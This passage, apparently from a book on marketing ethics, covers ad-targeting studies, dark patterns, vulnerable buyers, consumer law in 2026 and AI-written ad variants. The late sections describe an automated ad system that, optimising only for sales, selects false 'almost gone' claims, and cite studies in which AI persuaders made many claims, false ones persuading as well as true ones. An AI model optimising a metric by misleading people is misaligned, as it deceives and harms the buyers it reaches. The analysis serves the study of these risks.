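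Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised an objection in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* (2018). Facebook does not show advertisements at random to the people an advertiser selects. It auctions each viewing, and an advertisement is more likely to win if Facebook's software predicts that the person will respond to it. So the introverts who saw the quiet advertisement may have differed from the introverts who saw the loud one. If those who saw the quiet advertisement were keener on cosmetics, it would have sold more even if matching advertisements to personality had no effect. Matz and her co-authors replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results, which held when they took account of age.

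Later evidence shows that the problem is common. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Across 86 audience characteristics, 22 per cent of the differences between the audiences exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In tests that compared seeing an advertisement with not seeing it, the figure was 0.16 per cent. Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, point out that advertisers usually want to know how a campaign will do in practice, including whom the software will show it to. That is a fair point, but such tests don't help a researcher who wants to know whether the words persuaded anyone. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz, whose work appears in the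 American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), object mainly to people presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments.

The matching effect may still be real, but the 54 per cent may combine two things that differ ethically. Finding the women who already want a lipstick is what defenders of marketing say marketing software should do, while using a woman's shyness to make her want the lipstick is closer to what Crisp complains about.

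### The hidden messages of James Vicary

The New Jersey cinema story that Arrington and Crisp both use comes from James Vicary, a market researcher. In September 1957, a few months after Packard's book came out, he announced that he had flashed messages on a cinema screen in Fort Lee, each for 1/3000 of a second, telling the audience to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. Vicary said that over six weeks, with about 45,000 people attending, popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18 per cent.

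Vicary never published his data, and others who tried the technique found little effect. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "telephone now" 352 times during a television programme, and calls did not rise. Viewers who knew there was a hidden message were invited to guess it. Hundreds wrote in, but nobody guessed correctly, and almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary. In 1962 he admitted to the trade journal *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful. The hoax was apparently an attempt to save his failing business.

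Laboratory researchers have since found a small effect of roughly this kind. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, had Dutch students watch a screen on which the words "Lipton Ice" appeared for 23 milliseconds at a time, too briefly to notice. Other students were shown a meaningless string of the same letters. When asked straight afterwards, students who had been shown the brand name were more likely to choose Lipton's iced tea over a mineral water, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers made some students thirsty with a salty sweet and got the same result. In 2011, Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues found that the method works on thirsty people who don't usually drink the brand, but not on those who do.

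So a hidden message may sway someone who is already about to choose between two drinks. The experiments were small, and they gave no evidence that such a message could make a person leave a cinema seat to buy something, or that its effect would last until he reached a supermarket. But a thirsty student who takes the iced tea because of a word he could not see has been influenced in a way he had no chance to resist. Most people would object to a company doing this, even if it worked only one time in ten.

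### Total consumption and life satisfaction

Galbraith's complaint was more about how much people buy altogether than about which brand they buy. An elasticity for one brand doesn't show whether advertising raises total consumption, because a cola company's extra sales might come from its rivals or from people who would otherwise have drunk water. Shapiro and colleagues estimated how advertising by a brand's leading competitor affects the brand's sales. The effects were spread around zero, so brands did not generally lose sales when their leading competitor advertised. But if advertising raises the advertised brand's own sales so little, any losses it causes a rival would be hard to detect.

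The evidence is thinner for whole economies. Spending on advertising rises along with spending on goods, but many companies set their advertising budgets as a share of sales, so higher consumption also causes more advertising. In 1972 the economist Richard Schmalensee concluded that the influence ran mainly from consumption to advertising. *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (2018), by Benedetto Molinari and Francesco Turino, concludes instead that advertising makes Americans consume more and work longer to pay for it. Their model assumes that advertising affects what households want, so the result is better evidence of how large the effect might be than of whether it exists.

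Advertising bans are a better test. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992 and found that people smoked less where governments had banned tobacco advertising comprehensively. Partial bans made little or no difference, probably because companies moved their money to the media that were still allowed. This suggests that advertising can increase consumption of a whole category of product. Cigarettes are addictive, though, and governments that ban their advertising tend to discourage smoking in other ways too.

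Advertising could also make people less happy without making them buy more. In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (2019), Chloé Michel, Michelle Sovinsky, Eugenio Proto and Andrew Oswald combined surveys of about a million people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011 with figures on national advertising spending. When a country's advertising spending rose, its people tended to report lower satisfaction with their lives in the years that followed. Satisfaction was about 3 per cent lower when spending doubled. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for income, unemployment, and fixed differences between countries and years.

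This is what we would expect if many advertisements work like the deodorant commercial, by making people discontented with what they have. The timing also counts against one alternative explanation, that unhappy countries attract advertisers. But an earlier change in a country could have caused both the advertising and the unhappiness. When a government allows commercial television, for instance, advertising rises, and people may also sleep less, see their friends less and watch more news about crime. Having a million respondents doesn't solve this problem, because advertising varied only by country and year, which leaves several hundred observations at most. At eBay and on Facebook, researchers with far more detailed records got badly wrong answers until they ran an experiment, and nobody has been able to assign advertising to countries at random. The European result is a good reason to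 take the complaint seriously and to look for cases where a country's advertising changed for some unrelated reason, but it is not yet good evidence that advertising makes people discontented.

In her article *In defense of advertising* (1997), Barbara Phillips (not the Phillips of the "flawed indictment") accepts that Americans value consumption over other things, use goods to meet social needs and are increasingly dissatisfied, but argues that the underlying cause is capitalism. She may be right about where advertising comes from, but that wouldn't clear advertising, which could be one of the ways capitalism has these effects. Capitalism in general also can't easily explain why satisfaction would fall after the particular years when advertising rose.

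### Buyers who know the tricks

The effects may be weak partly because buyers have had a lot of practice in dealing with persuasion. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argue that people gradually build a theory of how others try to persuade them. They learn it from friends, working in shops, news reports and being fooled. When they meet a sales pitch, they draw on this knowledge along with what they know about the seller and the product.

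On this theory, the important moment is when someone first recognises a feature of a pitch as a tactic, which Friestad and Wright call a "change of meaning". A shopper may see "only 2 left" beside every pair of shoes on a site and realise that the site is trying to hurry her. From then on she learns something about the site from the message, but very little about the shoes. She won't necessarily become hostile. Friestad and Wright stress that people use this knowledge to pursue their own goals, and someone who sees exactly how the company is using the cola film to persuade them may still admire how well the company made it.

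People don't always use what they know about sales tactics, and they are less likely to spot a tactic when it is being used on them. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied how people judge shop assistants who flatter customers. When the motive for the flattery was obvious, both customers and onlookers were suspicious. When it was less obvious, people in the position of the customer, who had a purchase to think about, found the assistant more sincere than onlookers did.

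Recognising a tactic may not be enough to resist it either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes a test of political advertisements matched to readers' personalities. Software estimated how well each advertisement fitted the reader, and a pop-up warned them when the match seemed too close to be a coincidence. The matched advertisements remained more persuasive than unmatched ones despite the warnings. In an earlier study, people who were taught about their own personalities became better at detecting targeted advertisements, but the study did not measure whether the advertisements then persuaded them less.

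### Small averages and failed attempts

Michael Phillips is largely right about the typical advertisement. If another week of television advertising for a familiar brand adds almost nothing to sales, the company does not control its customers. Such a small effect also weakens the case for broad political controls, because a law restricting all advertising has real drawbacks, including higher eyeglass prices, and would prevent little harm per advertisement.

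But the average effect can be small even when a few people are badly harmed. Suppose an online casino shows an advertisement to a million people. Nearly all of them ignore it, but a hundred each lose $10,000 that they would otherwise have kept. The average effect is $1 a person, which a study of the whole campaign might well report as indistinguishable from zero, even though the advertisement ruined some lives. The eBay experiment found a milder version of this pattern, in which one group of users responded and another group, which cost much more to advertise to, did not respond at all. Matz and colleagues warn that a casino could aim its advertisements at people whose personalities make them prone to compulsive gambling, and the average effect would matter very little to a seller who did this.

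Phillips's conclusion also requires more than evidence that advertising has weak effects. He concedes that manipulative advertising is probably wrong if it works, but argues that it mostly doesn't. These premises show only that one reason for condemning it is missing. A pickpocket who finds an empty pocket has still done something wrong. Similarly, a retailer that displays a false "only 2 left" message lies to the shopper who disbelieves it and leaves as well as to the one who buys.

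How much it matters that an attempt at persuasion failed depends on why the attempt was wrong. If the only objection to the cola film is that it gives people a desire they would disown, it has not wronged the great majority of viewers, who go on drinking whatever they drank before. The false stock message, however, wronged every shopper, because the site gave them all a false assurance. The site owes all of them an apology, and a refund only to those who bought the shoes.

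## Pressure tactics and vulnerable buyers

At eleven at night, a lender texts two people the same offer of $500 by morning, stating the interest rate. One is a plumber whose van has broken down and who will lose three days' work without it. The other has just lost his rent money at an online casino and wants to win it back. The message is accurate, and it gives the plumber useful information. But if the lender chose the gambler because its data showed he had been gambling, it has exploited him.

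Studying the wording of the message would not reveal this difference. Some philosophers define manipulation partly by pressure, but the pressure a message puts on people also depends on who they are and when they read it.

### Lasting and momentary vulnerability

Buyers are vulnerable to a sales method if something about them or their situation makes it unusually hard to judge an offer or to refuse it. The vulnerability may last for years, as with early childhood, dementia or addiction, or it may be temporary, as with grief, exhaustion or a bad night at a casino. Need can also be lasting or temporary, and it often leaves a person's judgment intact. A driver stranded on a mountain road may know that $400 is a terrible price for a tow and pay it because the next truck is three hours away.

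A retired judge who is usually hard to fool about contracts may, in the week after her husband's death, accept the first coffin she sees. Time is often the best remedy for a temporary vulnerability like hers, so a decent undertaker can give her a price list and suggest that she call back tomorrow. Waiting a day doesn't help a four-year-old, whose vulnerability comes from age.

Calling a whole group vulnerable can be insulting. In 1990 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds withdrew Uptown, the first cigarette explicitly aimed at Black Americans, after protests from Black communities and criticism from the US health secretary. Black adults can understand a health warning as well as anyone else, so the better objection to Uptown is that nicotine makes it hard for any smoker to stop buying, and that the company was marketing a new brand to people who already had more than their share of smoking-related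 disease.

### Smith's consumer sovereignty test

The marketing scholar N. Craig Smith discusses Uptown in *Marketing Strategies for the Ethics Era* (1995), where he looks for a standard between "let the buyer beware" and "let the seller beware". His *consumer sovereignty test* requires marketers to make sure that the customers they aim at have three things:

- **Capability.** They can understand the offer and make a sensible decision about it. Age, education and income may all matter, and so may recent events. The FTC's 1983 rule for funeral homes rested largely on the vulnerability of the bereaved.
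- **Information.** They know enough to judge whether the product will meet their expectations. Sellers don't have to supply competitors' prices, but they should mention, for example, that a new model is about to replace this one.
- **Choice.** They can go to another supplier, without heavy costs for switching.

The plumber passes all three tests. The gambler has the information and could borrow elsewhere, but he is not in a fit state to decide. The stranded driver has the information and is fit to decide, but has no alternative.

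Smith admits that the test is paternalistic, but replies that a marketer who knows what is good for customers can often just tell them. He discusses the Samurai, an off-road vehicle that Suzuki advertised to young drivers as if it were an ordinary car. Dealers could have asked buyers to read and sign a page of safety information before a test drive, and offered driving lessons. This is a good answer for the Samurai, but the gambler already knows the odds. In his case, the lender would have to delay or refuse the loan, which really is paternalistic. Smith also leaves open the question "How much sovereignty is enough?", so two honest managers could apply his test to the same loan and disagree.

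### Advertising to young children

Advertising aimed at a four-year-old fails the capability part of Smith's test. In 2004 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that children under about eight generally don't understand that advertisements are trying to persuade them. Giving a young child more information wouldn't help, because the child can't use it.

*Ethics of Business Ads Directed at Children* argues that advertising to children is always manipulative, because young children can't yet make free and informed decisions about what to buy and have no defence of their own against persuasion. On this argument, anyone who uses persuasive techniques on them takes advantage of their vulnerability, whereas advertising to adults need not be manipulative because adults can weigh a persuasive message.

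Taken literally, the argument is too broad. A dentist may put up a poster of a smiling crocodile brushing its teeth, and a four-year-old can't assess that appeal either. But the dentist uses the child's trust for the child's benefit, while a cereal company with a cartoon tiger uses it to sell sugary cereal. The argument is more convincing if it covers only sellers who profit by exploiting children's inability to judge. That would still cover most commercials for toys and sweets.

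The best reply is that a child may want the cereal, but a parent decides whether to buy it, and the parent has the capability, information and choice that Smith requires. Parents also know their children better than any regulator does. This reply is strong for a $200 bicycle, since no child can buy one alone.

The reply that parents decide what to buy is weaker where the company relies on the child to wear the parent down. A mother who buys the cereal on the fifth request has made a decision, but the company has used her son to pressure her. European law forbids advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. The reply also fails when children can spend money by themselves, as in many video games. Even when a parent refuses, the child still wants the product, and the two may still argue in the shop.

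If parents really make the decision, the company could advertise to them instead. A ban on advertising to young children would therefore hurt sellers less than it might seem, because they would lose only the audience that can't judge their claims. Countries have set very different rules. According to Milne Publishing's textbook chapter *Marketing Ethics*, Sweden and Norway prohibited all advertising aimed at children, while Greece kept toy advertisements off the air between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Holland required advertisements for sweets to show a toothbrush.

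### Scarcity notices, countdowns and cancellation

Adults encounter pressure tactics mostly through dark patterns, which are website or app designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The European Commission estimates that more than 80 per cent of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative tactics, and that these cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, as Kitson (2026) reports in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*.

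A scarcity notice such as "only 2 left" works partly by stopping the shopper from looking elsewhere. Suppose half of all sites sell a pair of shoes for $80 and half for $120. On Stigler's reasoning about search, a shopper who checks three sites pays $85 on average, while one who buys from the first site pays $100. She may sensibly give up the expected $15 saving to be sure of getting the shoes if the notice is true, but she gets nothing in return if it is false.

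A countdown timer gives a shopper a deadline, which is false if the timer restarts whenever she reloads the page. A shop can make the deadline true by ending one sale at midnight and starting another in the morning. May D&F, a Denver department store, did nearly this without a timer. More than 97 per cent of a sample of 5,340 household items sold at "sale" prices, and one cutlery set was on sale for two years. The store's lawyers presented a survey in which only 12 per cent of shoppers relied much on a shop's "original" price, but in 1990 a court found that the store had broken Colorado's consumer protection law. Each advertisement for a sale that never ends may suggest that shoppers should hurry, even though they have no reason to.

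Hard-to-cancel subscriptions rely on customers delaying rather than hurrying. Someone who never uses a $15 monthly subscription could save $180 a year by cancelling. But if cancelling takes an irritating half hour, putting it off until tomorrow costs only about 50 cents, so delaying can look reasonable every evening for a year. Sunstein calls such obstacles "sludge". In Smith's terms, the company has raised the cost of switching after the customer has signed up.

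The lawyers Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well such designs work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy. The survey site then told them it had enrolled them in an identity-theft protection plan, with a monthly fee after a free period. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including a "recommended" button for accepting and no equally simple way to decline. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, which added extra screens with a timer that they had to sit through before they could refuse.

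| Design | Share who accepted the plan | Extra acceptances per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 145 |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 306 |

So more than half of the people who accepted under the mild design would probably have declined a plain offer. Raising the fee from $2.99 to $8.99 a month made no clear difference to how many accepted. The aggressive design made people angry but the mild one didn't, which gives a company that cares about its reputation a reason to choose the mild one. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild patterns. In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked particularly well.

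These effects are much larger than those of television advertising. One reason is that a commercial has to influence a purchase days later, whereas a dark pattern acts on the click that makes the purchase. The experiment may overstate what companies can earn this way, since the plan was invented and nobody paid for it. A real customer might notice the first charge and complain. But participants were randomly assigned to the designs, so the differences between the groups are trustworthy.

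### Ryan Calo on each buyer's weak moment

The sites in these examples treat all visitors alike. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo argues that sellers will go further and tailor their tactics to each customer. He builds on Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar's earlier argument that competition pushes firms to exploit predictable errors in people's choices. A price of $9.99 is a familiar example, but every customer in the shop sees the same price. Calo adds that online sellers keep detailed records of each customer and design the screen on which the customer decides, so they can find out which errors a particular person makes, and when. He imagines a man trying to avoid snacks who receives a text from the nearest doughnut shop just when he is least able to resist.

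In 2013 the media agency PHD published a survey of when American women felt least attractive, found that Monday was the worst day, and advised beauty brands to concentrate their advertising in "prime vulnerability moments". That advice relied on an average for all women. With enough data, a seller could time advertising to when a particular woman feels unattractive, such as an evening when she has just untagged herself from a photograph.

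Defenders of targeting can answer that good service also depends on timing. People want to hear about umbrellas when it rains. A pharmacy that reminds a diabetic customer to reorder insulin uses intimate data about a serious need, and she will probably be grateful. On this view, a lender that waits to advertise until the plumber's van breaks down has spared the plumber dozens of irrelevant messages.

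This is a good defence of using data to learn what people need, but Calo's doughnut shop uses data to learn when a man can't refuse. A useful check is whether the offer would do about as well if the buyer could sleep on it. The plumber will still want the loan the next morning, but the gambler may not, and a lender whose profits depend on reaching him before then has reason to know that. The news sites that sold Maya things by playing on her unconscious fears would probably fail this check too.

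Both sides face the difficulty that the seller may never distinguish the two cases. Software that picks whatever time brings the most sales will find the rainy afternoon and the bad night equally well, and nobody at the company needs to know why eleven at night works. Under Sher's definition, which depends on what the marketer believes, such a company may not be manipulating anyone. That seems too generous if the company could easily have checked who was borrowing at that hour.

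Calo was mostly predicting in 2014, and later experiments with personality matching found only small effects on sales. But those experiments tested ads for cosmetics and games on ordinary users. They provide little evidence about what a lender could do with a gambler's bank records, or about messages that AI writes for one person. Calo suggests that companies could offer a paid version of their services without such tracking, and that review boards could examine how they experiment on customers. A subscription fee would give a company less reason to study its users' weaknesses, but the poorest users, who may be among the most vulnerable, would be the least likely to pay it.

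### The law in late 2026

American law treats pressure mainly as a problem of deception or consent. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's case over Prime, its subscription service, without admitting wrongdoing. The sum consists of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC had accused Amazon of enrolling people without their consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War, and by the FTC's count it took four pages and six clicks. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

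The settlement binds only Amazon. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down a general FTC rule on easy cancellation because of a flaw in how the agency adopted it. The FTC can still sue other companies under existing statutes, but one case at a time.

The European Union's 2005 directive puts pressure tactics in a separate category, called aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision. Authorities consider persistence, obstacles to cancelling, and whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgment. A kitchen salesman who ignores a buyer's request to leave their home clearly breaks the directive, which specifically bans this. It also bans rushing buyers by falsely stating that an offer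 will last only a very short time.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing this directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would carry over the existing rules and add new ones on dark patterns, personalisation and addictive design. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so the text may change.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban online designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, along with a list of practices it treats as always unfair. The list includes false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A company could turn a free trial into a paid subscription only after sending a reminder and getting the customer's active acceptance (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*).

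The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The current directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new wording would add any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. The widow choosing a coffin would be covered, but probably not someone merely tired. The DSA Observatory (2026) wanted the law to go further by treating any exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of a trader's professional duties.

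The proposal restricts targeting less than Calo's argument would require. Sellers could not use profiling to aim advertisements at people they know to be minors, or base any targeting on sensitive data such as health records. The doughnut shop would break this rule if it used a man's medical history, but not if it relied only on noticing when he buys doughnuts. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising leaves it out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Another article would ban harmful personalised prices when the seller knows with reasonable certainty that a buyer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to find out whether a buyer is either, which protects buyers' privacy but also gives sellers a reason not to ask.

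Before the proposal appeared, the technology industry's association, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), objected that existing law already covers false urgency, manipulative design and subscription traps. This is true at least of false claims such as "only 2 left", which have been unlawful for two decades. But if most popular sites still use such tactics, the existing rules have not deterred them. This supports the less noticed half of the Commission's plan, which would let it investigate large cases itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

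Sunstein would go beyond a list of forbidden designs and create a right not to be manipulated, which he proposes in his 2025 book on manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies this right to artificial intelligence, social pressure and sludge, among other things. He would start with the most egregious cases, where a seller takes people's money or time without their real consent. A subscription that takes two clicks to start and an hour to end is such a case on almost any theory of manipulation. A true "only 2 left" message that flashes red as the shopper tries to leave is less clear. To decide that case under either Sunstein's right or the Commission's ban, a judge would need a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

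## Advertising written by AI in thousands of versions

A shop that advertises on Facebook or Google in 2026 can have the platform write its ads. The shop supplies a product page, a budget and a goal such as sales, and generative AI does much of the remaining work, including producing text and images. Meta announced a set of such tools in June 2026. According to Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance.

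Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes a feature that makes several variations of an advertisement and shows each person the one they are most likely to respond to. Google's equivalent draws headlines and descriptions from the shop's website. Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* explains that the feature is on by default, and that the generated text runs only if Google predicts it will do better than the shop's own. Google reviews and refreshes the text at least every 48 hours. By the second quarter of 2026, Meta's automated campaigns alone were earning money at a rate of more than $75 billion a year, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

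Rewriting an advertisement can change what it claims. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for programmers, includes a sample in which the advertiser's line offers a "cool LED TV at cheap price". One suggested replacement calls the price "unbeatable", and another refers to "high-quality options". The original mentions neither quality nor competitors' prices. The sample is only an illustration, and a court would probably treat both phrases as puffery, but they show how easily a request for livelier wording can produce a stronger claim.

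### How a system can select misleading versions

Suppose a shoe shop lets an AI system write 1,000 versions of an advertisement for one model of shoe. Of these, 950 are honest, and 2.0 per cent of the people who see them buy the shoes. The other 50 are misleading, and 2.6 per cent of the people who see them buy. Some of the misleading versions, for example, change "popular", the word on the product page, to "almost gone", although the warehouse holds hundreds of pairs. The shop didn't ask for false claims, and nobody reads the versions before they run.

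The system sees only how many people bought. Chance affects that number, and the usual measure of how much is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a true rate *p* and *n* showings,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Showings per version | Expected sales, honest version | Expected sales, misleading version | Standard error, honest version | Misleading versions among the 50 best sellers |
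|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 26 | 0.44 points | about 16 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 0.04 points | 50 |

After 1,000 showings each, many honest versions have outsold misleading ones by luck. But if the system keeps the 50 best sellers, about a third of them will be misleading, compared with a twentieth of the original set. After 100,000 showings each, luck hardly matters, because the gap of 0.6 points is more than ten times the standard error, and the system keeps exactly the 50 misleading versions. If it then shows them to another million people, the shop sells about 26,000 pairs instead of 20,000.

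A system that learns from wording could detect a gap of this size much sooner. If 50 versions use similar phrases and each has been shown 1,000 times, those phrases have been shown 50,000 times in total, which is enough to detect it. A gap one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many showings. A corner shop may never collect that much data, but a platform that pools results from many shops could.

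The example depends on counting only sales. If the shop also told the system which shoes customers had sent back, and misled customers returned more of them, the system might select the honest versions. This would work well against a false claim about waterproofing, which the first rainy day exposes, but badly against a false "almost gone", because the shopper receives the shoes she ordered and may never learn that she had no reason to hurry.

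### Preferences, purchases and donations

The example also assumes that the misleading versions sell better. Experiments on AI-written persuasion have mostly tested whether AI writes better advertisements than people do, not whether misleading advertisements sell better.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested this with advertisements for an invented phone. In their first study, 400 people saw one-line messages meant for readers high in openness to experience or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. People wrote some of the messages, and GPT-3.5, an old language model, wrote the others. Participants then chose among four messages and picked one written by the AI 51 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. After reading an AI message written for people high in openness, those readers rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, while other readers rated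 theirs at 3.69. Messages written for people high in neuroticism did no better with them than with anyone else.

The second study used newer models and complete advertisements with pictures. Each of 800 people saw one AI-made and one human-made advertisement side by side, and 59 per cent preferred the AI's. The AI did best when the advertisements cited experts or the product's popularity. It had no clear advantage when they appealed to scarcity, and participants' comments suggested that they distrusted urgency whoever had written it. This is somewhat reassuring in the shoe example, but survey comments are weak evidence of what people do when a pair they want seems to be running out.

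The result depends on only eight advertisements, however many people judged them, because each group of 200 saw a single pair. The people who recognised the AI's work were also split almost evenly, with 50.3 per cent having chosen it and 49.7 per cent the human advertisement. Meguellati and colleagues conclude that the AI's work won even among these people, but they compare the 50.3 per cent with the 40.9 per cent of all participants who chose the human advertisement.

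Above all, nobody bought a phone, and people can prefer an advertisement because it is beautiful and still keep the phone they have. Even measures of real behaviour can disagree. In the earlier Facebook campaign for cosmetics, matching messages to personality changed purchases but not clicks.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI messages are more persuasive when they are tailored to the reader. Meguellati and colleagues review four studies in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than general ones. In a debating experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two thirds of trials when it had some demographic facts about the listener. But Lisa Argyle and her co-authors found that tailored messages were only slightly more persuasive than a well-written general one, and gains were also limited in an experiment on political issues.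 Much of this research concerns opinions, and it gives little reason to expect a large effect on shopping. The system in the shoe example doesn't need a profile of the reader, since it can find the misleading versions by counting sales.

The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from a study of charitable giving. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people held a typed conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, some to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and the rest had an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

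The participants were deciding what to do with real money, but the situation was very different from an ordinary purchase. They had agreed to take part in a study, the conversations lasted about ten minutes, and they were giving away money they had only just received. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers, though that may not matter to an advertiser who wants a single immediate sale.

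The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves. If its facts were true, its approach was closer to rational persuasion than test advertisement D's use of a photograph of a suffering child. Participants also felt, more than those who met the canvassers, that the AI had led them from small commitments to larger ones, so the facts may not have been all that persuaded them.

Three other experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, on political opinions, suggest why AI persuades so well. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while expert debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners could hardly tell which conversations contained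 more falsehoods.

This supports a weaker assumption than the one in the shoe example. If true and false claims persuade equally well, a system that selects for persuasion will neither favour false claims nor filter them out. A false claim will have an advantage where the truth gives people no reason to act. For example, a shop with 212 pairs of shoes in stock can sell some tonight by saying they are "almost gone", but probably not by stating the real number.

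### The case for automated advertising

Defenders of these tools can point to sellers who could never afford an advertising agency. A woman who repairs violins in a small town can now produce a decent advertisement in an afternoon, even if she knows nothing about writing one. Google offers its generated text in eight languages, so a violinist across the border may find her too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could similarly help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. Stigler's argument about search also applies, because buyers who hear of more sellers can compare more prices.

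Fitting a message to a person can also make it more informative. A pram has dozens of features, and a short advertisement has room for perhaps two. Parents with a small car want to know its folded size, while a father who runs wants to know about the wheels. An advertisement meant for everyone would probably leave out both details and show a smiling baby. Google's tool takes account of what people search for, so parents who type "pram for small boot" may see the measurement they need. In that case, the versions present different true facts, and the system shows each buyer the most useful one.

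Selection does not always favour falsehood. Nelson's argument about search qualities implies that lying is seldom profitable when buyers can check a claim before they buy. People also misled buyers without AI, as the makers of the "Cashmora" sweater did. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion it replaces. In their experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, though others were much less accurate. Automated advertisements also leave a record. Google lists its generated text in reports to the advertiser, whereas nobody has a transcript of what a kitchen salesman told a couple in their home.

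The argument about prams is the best of these, and an advertiser who accepts it could give the system a list of checked facts and let it choose only among them. The parents would still see the folded size. The violin repairer's advantage over her rivals will shrink once they use the same tools, but she will still have saved the cost of an agency. These arguments are a good defence of the 950 honest versions in the shoe example, but not of the other 50. The shop could discard those and still sell shoes to 2 per cent of viewers.

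### Whether manipulation needs intent

Suppose a shopper buys the shoes tonight because one of those 50 versions said they were almost gone. The advertisement misled her, even if no one intended it to. It is harder to decide whether anyone manipulated her.

Some definitions of manipulation don't require intent. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware characterised it as influence that the target doesn't know about or understand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The shopper fits this description because she doesn't know that the words on her screen were kept because they made earlier shoppers hurry. But the target's ignorance isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. If a faulty lamp makes a butcher's meat look redder, his customers don't understand what is influencing them, yet nobody is manipulating them.

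Unlike the lamp, the advertisement is there because of its effect. Some orchids look and smell like female bees, and males that try to mate with them carry off their pollen. Biologists call this deception, although no orchid intends anything, because the resemblance spread by fooling bees. The "almost gone" message spread through the shop's campaign in much the same way. In this sense an advertisement can be manipulative without a manipulator, though blaming the advertisement would be as pointless as blaming the orchid.

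Other definitions do require intent, but they differ over what someone must intend. Under Sher's test, the marketer must intend to undermine how people normally decide, and the owner of the shoe shop doesn't. The philosopher Alan Strudler, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, thinks it is enough that someone changes another person's behaviour as they want, by a process that works only because that person doesn't know about it. The owner wants the sale, and the message works only because the shopper doesn't know how it came about or that it is false. So Strudler's description seems to fit, even though the owner knows no more about the process than the shopper does.

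Sher's stricter condition has some merit, because calling someone a manipulator is an accusation, and the owner only uploaded a product page. But under that condition, an owner who never opens the sales report also escapes blame, as did the lender that didn't check who was borrowing at night.

A compromise is to call the influence "manipulation-like". Cohen sees manipulation as a cluster of resembling cases. On this view, the message has none of the features that concern an influencer's intentions, but it has others, such as a lack of transparency and the use of a psychological weakness. The shopper can then object to the message without accusing anybody of plotting against her, but the label doesn't establish who should have prevented it.

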